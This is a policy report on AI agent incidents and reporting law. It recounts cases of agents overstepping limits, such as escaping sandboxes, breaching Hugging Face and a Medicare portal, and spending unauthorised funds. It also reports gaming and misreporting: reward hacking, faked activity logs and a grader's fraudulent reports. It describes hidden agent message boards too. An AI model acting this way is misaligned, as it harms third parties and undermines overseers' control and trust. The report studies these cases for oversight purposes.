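# Who should investigate serious AI incidents when developers stop disclosing

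## What counts as an AI incident, and what an investigation has to establish

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit that its operator set. Some incidents are small, such as a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the computer stopped working (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). Others affect third parties. By September 2026, agents had broken out of testing environments into other companies' systems and had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

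An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools, such as a web browser or a bank account. The model's developer, the company that trained it, usually has the fullest record of what the agent did. The public learned of the 2026 cases from developers, from companies whose systems the agents entered, from independent researchers and from government testers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. If they chose to say less, somebody else would have to find out what happened. Who could do that depends on what counts as an incident and what the investigation requires.

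### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

Older definitions of an AI incident are based on harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both as incidents, including events that could have caused harm but did not. Two databases could therefore correctly report very different numbers of incidents for the same year.

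In October 2026 three US agencies added a definition that does not require harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or ensures human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The event may happen in development, testing or use, and it may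 affect nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

A hypothetical example shows how a control incident differs from an ordinary cyberattack. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a bug in a copy of a payroll program, on a network that should have no route to the internet. Without being told to, the agent escapes through a misconfigured gateway and uses a stray password to log in to a real payroll company's server, which contains the answer. This is a control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident for the payroll company. If a thief used the same password to copy the same files, the payroll company's loss would be identical, but it would only be a cyberattack because no AI system crossed its operator's limits. If the thief had instead hidden text on a web page telling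 the agent to break in (prompt injection), the agencies would treat the agent's actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. If an engineer had noticed the open gateway an hour before the agent did, the developer would have had a near miss.

The agencies treat an AI system as the *source* of a control incident, and a system or its information as the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. This difference affects where an investigator has to look for the cause. The payroll company's own security staff could probably work out how the intruder got in, but they could not work out why an agent with a harmless task went looking for a way out. That depends on how the agent was trained and how the test was set up, and the developer holds both pieces of information.

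Control incidents need not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted that instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August, and processed none of them. The episode fits the federal definition well, but it would be hard to classify as an incident under the OECD's wording because it is unclear who was harmed.

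That definition is still imprecise. It depends heavily on the word "significant", and the agencies leave a common severity score to future work while asking each organisation to set its own criteria. A developer that wanted to report less could set narrow ones. The NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, also described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Read literally, that wording could exclude an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside the company, which the guidance includes, and include an agent that acts on a prompt injection, which the guidance treats separately.

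The term "near miss" is also used loosely in practice. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, applied it to two events at its own offices, although in one of them thieves stole an access key and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit with model providers. METR said that outside attackers were responsible for both events, and that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

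### Four separate jobs

Responding to an AI incident involves noticing that it happened, telling an authority (reporting) or the public (disclosure), establishing from evidence what happened and why (investigation), and sometimes deciding who was at fault and what they owe. People often ask for "incident reporting" when they want all four.

Real cases show that detecting, reporting and investigating incidents are separate jobs. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this only in late September, as Hoefer recounts, and the department learned of it in early October. A duty to report could not have helped in August, because Anthropic did not yet know about the tip. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed,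 according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Even when a developer reports an incident, an investigation may not follow. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation.

One body need not do all this, because the jobs require different positions and powers. Detection has to be continuous and close to the machines, so the developer's or victim's monitors will do most of it, whoever does the rest. An investigator can arrive later, if the evidence survives, and needs technical skill and independence from the developer. A court or regulator that assigns blame must give the accused a fair procedure, and its involvement may change what people are willing to write down. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew would be as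 useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

Existing schemes divide the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the developers' industry body, treats the three activities in its title as distinct. California's 2025 law on advanced AI relies on companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out this approach. An older proposal, summarised in *The Need for an Effective AI Incident Reporting Framework*, would have an independent agency analyse the root causes of incidents that others report, as agencies do in transport and healthcare.

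When the work is divided, an incident can be dropped at any hand-over. A monitor may flag a run that no one reviews, or a regulator may receive a report that it lacks the staff to pursue. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found no concerted US policy effort even to monitor and compile AI incidents. The 2026 federal guidance covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, but it is voluntary and leaves the organisation that ran the agent to collect and analyse the evidence.

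### The evidence a full investigation would need

An investigation has to establish the causes of an incident as well as a timeline of the agent's actions. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. If a malicious web page induces an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the developer's failure to filter such text is a system factor, and each suggests a different repair.

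The aviation accident classification scheme that Ezell and colleagues take as an example covers the unsafe act, the conditions around it, the supervision above it and the organisation. These levels matter for AI incidents too. Matias and Zhang describe the OpenAI test that led to the summer's best-known breach as having insufficient safeguards. An agent's transcript, which records its actions and any written reasoning during one run, could show how the agent exploited that weakness, but not who approved the test or what they knew.

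A full investigation would therefore draw on six kinds of evidence, and most of them rarely leave the developer's premises.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Does it leave the developer's premises? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with reasoning | What the agent did, in what order, and what it wrote about its plans | Sometimes, usually as excerpts the developer picks |
| Infrastructure logs | Which machines the agent reached, when, and with whose credentials | The developer's logs seldom do; an outside victim has its own |
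| The model itself | Whether the behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | Outsiders can test a released model; an unreleased one normally stays inside |
| Training records | Why the model tends to behave as it does | Rarely, and then mostly as the developer's summary |
| Safety decisions | Who approved the run, and which warnings they had | Published policies do; internal messages do so mainly through leaks or legal demands |
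| Staff testimony | What people knew and did not write down | Only when staff choose to speak or the law obliges them to |

These kinds of evidence depend on one another. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. An investigator who finds no sign of cheating in a transcript therefore needs the training records to judge how far to trust it. When several agents share a task, a single transcript may not contain the relevant decision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for activity logs, notes that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work.

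Having all the records does not guarantee an answer either. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. Outsiders with the same records might have done no better, though they could have tested other explanations.

Organizations outside the developer hold some of the evidence from the start. The State Department received the visa forms and the Philadelphia police received the tip, so both had part of the record before Anthropic said anything. But such recipients generally can't tell that an AI agent was the sender, or whose agent it was. This is why GovAI's recommendations include more reliable attribution of agents.

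An investigator can also examine evidence where it is held. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. Under such an arrangement, the records stay with the company, and the researchers give outsiders an account of them. Testimony is harder to obtain through an intermediary. METR's president testified about the Hugging Face case to a US Senate subcommittee as the head of an outside evaluation group, not as one of the people who had set up the test (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

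### What it means to stop disclosing

A developer can stop disclosing without announcing it. In the simplest case it publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has found nothing or is hiding what it found.

Delay is easier to detect, at least afterwards. The Philadelphia police complained that they were notified roughly two months after the false tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the event, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the wait by only days. A developer that looks for incidents less often can therefore disclose them later and still meet every such deadline.

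A developer can also disclose less without stopping entirely. It may invite an investigation but limit the questions, dates and systems that investigators may examine. GovAI finds that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Or the developer may allow a broad investigation and redact the result. According to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), the six METR researchers at Anthropic may publish their conclusions freely except for sensitive information. How much they can publish then depends on how broadly the parties interpret "sensitive", and readers cannot judge that unless the investigators describe what they had to leave out.

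The last form is confidential reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA list notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate practices, so a company can notify the government without telling the public. The White House's Super Intelligence Force declared in October 2026 that developers must immediately "disclose" incidents, but the process it then commissioned is for alerting federal officials. Companies also share some information confidentially with each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but finds the details of its use unclear. Confidential reporting is much better than silence for preventing the next incident, provided the recipients act on it, but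 the public can't tell the two apart.

Five kinds of investigator might fill the gap:

- Experts whom the developer invites, such as METR, can see a great deal, on terms the developer has accepted.
- A permanent investigation board, set up by law, would examine serious incidents to learn their causes and would leave punishment to others.
- Regulators, legislatures and courts can demand documents and testimony from a developer that would rather not provide them.
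- Journalists and outside researchers work from what victims, insiders and public traces can tell them, and need no one's permission to begin.
- Incident databases collect accounts of many events and look for patterns that no single case would show.

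## How the serious incidents of 2026 became public

By early December 2026 no leading AI developer had announced that it would stop disclosing incidents, and none had clearly cut back, though this remains a risk. Disclosure grew over the year. OpenAI opened a public page of cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic published an assessment of break-ins by its own models. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the leading companies were increasing their self-governance.

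The risk that developers will stop disclosing incidents is realistic, because companies made most of these disclosures at their own discretion, often late or incompletely. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. In the Hugging Face case and in a breach of an Australian government website, the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI did.

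### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The test took place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

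The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory. They left messages for one another on that server, at first in files and later in the names of folders. They also exploited flaws in the server to send requests to the internet.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the sequence of events. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset built so that when Hugging Face's servers opened it, they returned confidential information, including credentials for the company's live systems. Later that day, agents were running their own commands on those systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised worker (one of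 the units that process the platform's datasets) to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI attributes the agents' attack on Hugging Face to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. But METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that examined part of the episode at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

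Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, in a separate chain of events, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two cases were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI, the company might have taken much longer to recognise its part in the intrusion.

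OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later.

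### What OpenAI published about the attack

OpenAI released its account in stages. On 24 July, three days after its first announcement, it promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Hugging Face published its own detailed post-mortem on 29 July. OpenAI staff presented some findings at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and OpenAI published the full report three weeks later.

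The 37-page report discloses a good deal, including the missed warnings of May, June and July and a timeline that dates most steps of the attack to the minute. It also describes how training had rewarded some of the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to copy the original, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as one of the relevant training runs went on, which no outsider could have established from Hugging Face's logs.

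Forlini points out that the report also omits the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use or change, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's wording encouraged the agents to keep going no matter what. OpenAI's report contains no code, while Hugging Face's post-mortem includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI quotes one short request that an agent left for a missing file, but it illustrates the later, more elaborate communication with a hypothetical message, although its staff had shown real ones at Black Hat. The report refers to one affected company as "Organization 1" instead of naming it.

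Some of these omissions could have ordinary explanations. A company whose service the agents misused may prefer not to be named, and attack code can help other attackers. The lack of information about people's decisions is more serious. Outsiders know in detail how the agents got out but much less about why nobody stopped them. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. It writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Another team had seen the board in May, and OpenAI does not explain why the information failed to reach those leaders. It presents the document as an account of technical lessons and says that it is reviewing its response processes separately.

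### The Medicare portal

The delay was longer in the Australian case, and more of it came after the developer knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November after a senator requested them.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

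OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched the records of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach. It did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used to read internal files and create a small test file on the server. OpenAI added that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

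Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Its security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, nearly three months after the agent had used it. Anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it too. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

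The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay. The tabled messages show that officials were also worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. But OpenAI made a slow response more likely by emailing a tip-off inbox, because such an email looks like a routine report from an outside security researcher. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

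OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company conceded that it should have handled its response better. Fischer and Presta note its specific admission that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. To fix the vulnerability, the agency needed to know only which website the agent had entered and how. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument for waiting, which is that an early notice may be wrong or cause needless alarm.

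### Anthropic's incidents and the UK report

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

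The first of these disclosures came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. That timing and OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach both fit Matias and Zhang's observation that the Hugging Face breach led developers to find similar incidents. If OpenAI had kept quiet in July, other companies might have had less reason to search their own records, and some of the year's cases might still be unknown.

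The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident that is not among Anthropic's four cases, so anyone who relied only on Anthropic's assessment would have missed it.

Two further Anthropic incidents that Hoefer recounts, the visa applications and the false police tip, reached public authorities directly. The model submitted visa forms in May and again in August, so whatever Anthropic knew or did after May had not stopped the behaviour. Anthropic was slow to find the false tip, but the Philadelphia police heard about it within days of Anthropic noticing it. OpenAI was slow to find its own incident, and Services Australia did not hear about the breach until four weeks after OpenAI had documented it.

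### Nineteen cases and tens of thousands of episodes

OpenAI began to disclose incidents more systematically in the autumn. On 16 September it published six reports under a new framework that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally.

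By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". These short reports quote the agents' reasoning, which the long report on Hugging Face only summarised.

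Three weeks earlier, Mills (2026) had reported a far larger number in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes, website hijackings and attempts to evade monitors.

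OpenAI's count of 19 published incidents is not comparable with the Axios figure of tens of thousands. OpenAI's figure covers only its own cases, each of which it had examined and chosen to write up. The Axios figure covers at least two companies and includes episodes still under investigation, failed attempts, and some tests in which a company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the episodes in the Axios figure were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

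The two figures probably also count different things. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That is one case on a disclosure page, but someone counting the runs in which a model misbehaved could count it as 700. Extensive testing can also produce large totals. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial experiment where it could not solve the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

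The larger figure still matters because Mills's sources described the incidents as comparable to those OpenAI had recently disclosed, and said many were not yet public. Nineteen is therefore unlikely to be a complete count of the cases outsiders would want to know about. The number missing depends on how many of the remaining incidents meet OpenAI's criteria for publication, which only people with access to the companies' records can currently find out.

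### How long disclosure took

An incident can stay hidden because the developer has not noticed it, the developer has not told the victim, or nobody has told the public. In the Medicare case, the developer took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the victim, and the public learned of it 13 days after that. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to recognise its agents' part in it, then told the victim the same day and the public a day later. Slow detection accounts for much of the delay in 2026.

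There are signs that detection and disclosure are improving. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs for misbehaviour, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the most recent case on its page, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. The case was public within ten days.

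The table compares six of the cases. A dash means these accounts give no date for that step. The table probably understates how long incidents stay hidden, because it cannot include incidents that no one noticed or that a developer noticed and kept to itself.

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Those affected told | Made public | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | 8–13 July | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 8 days from the end of the attack to OpenAI's announcement |
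| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister | 96 days |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | — | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
| OpenAI: grader's fraudulent reports | 6 October | — | — | By 16 October | 10 days at most |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | — | — | By autumn | About three months or more for the May forms |
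| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Autumn | About two months or more |

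## What developers are legally required to report

Most developers that disclosed incidents in 2026 had no clear legal duty to do so. California and the European Union had reporting rules in force for developers of the most capable models. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The US federal government had issued demands and voluntary guidance, but Congress had not passed a general statute. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition the three states use.

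### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The act covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The model need not be on sale. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

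1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

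A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

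This threshold is high. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item unless somebody was hurt. San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened a provision on hacking so that companies need to report it only when physical harm occurs. Only the fourth item can apply before anyone is harmed.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report if it learns more,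 but does not have to.

The office must review these reports, but the act does not require it or anyone else to investigate. The office may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain them, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

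A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the state attorney general can bring the case. San Francisco Public Press notes that an early draft set the maximum at $10 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are also confidential, and they cover what a company thinks could happen, so a developer could submit every one on time without mentioning a particular model's escape.

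### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but, according to Fischer and Presta, use essentially the same definition as California. San Francisco Public Press found that an earlier version of the New York bill would have required reports even when an incident had only the potential to cause serious harm.

In New York, a new agency called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang argue that the law still leaves large gaps because it identifies the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might never know. Matias and Zhang want reporting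 duties to extend to the other companies involved in deploying AI.

### The European Union's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most powerful class. They must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the European Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

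A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, but said the guidance did not cover Article 55.

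The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers one way to meet their obligations, and it turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A developer that signs the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. The law firm BCLP gives the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. The longest deadline is 15 days. The Future of Life Institute adds that developers must provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires no such follow-up.

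The Code is optional, and a developer can show the AI Office that it complies by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on these models. That was 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Neither Article 55 nor the Code gives the public a right to see the reports, and GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report arrives.

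### Data breaches and listed companies

Some older US laws apply to AI developers as they do to any other company. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the two most relevant. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. All 50 states also require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

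These laws protect investors and people whose data has leaked, and neither type requires an investigation into why an AI system misbehaved. An agent that switches off its own monitoring may cost shareholders nothing and expose nobody's data. The SEC rule could become more important because Anthropic filed for a planned stock market listing in October. Once listed, it would have to disclose cybersecurity incidents that it judged material.

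### The federal government's demands and voluntary channel

No US federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require them to report, for example, attempts to evade human oversight, but Congress had not passed it when they wrote in September.

The White House began to demand reports in October. After learning that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications, its Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and immediately correct any such behaviour, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the task force had no statutory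 authority, so a developer would not break any law by ignoring the demand, though it would be defying officials who could cause it problems in other ways.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The officials discussed no new laws or rules.

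By the next reported meeting, on 12 November, the emphasis had moved towards encouraging reports, partly from the victims of attacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported that officials had discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. These operators include banks, energy companies and emergency services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which adds that the meeting also covered standards for AI developers. However, Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) pointed out that the US law that supports sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire in December.

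*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent, differs from the Reuters account. It says the task force advised agencies to limit the liability of AI companies themselves for 12 months if they report critical incidents. Reuters is the more reliable source. The difference matters because a bank that reports an attack can describe the break-in but usually not the agent behind it. Emergent also says Michael was still working with companies on how they should report. If so, the system commissioned in October was unfinished a month later.

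Developers can also report incidents through a separate, voluntary channel. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA invites them to tell the agencies about control incidents and near misses. According to Hoefer, it also asks them to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root causes, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This is close to a full investigation, but the developer conducts it and can decline to do so, and the guidance does not require anyone to publish the results.

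### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on how the law defines a reportable incident.

The first three items in California's definition do not fit the attack, because no one is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion. The attack resembled part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had evaded their developer's control. But the second item also requires the catastrophic harm to have occurred.

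The fourth item is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks very much like deception that subverts a developer's monitoring.

The act excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so an agent that deceives its developer during such a test could still be covered. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text is narrower than that.

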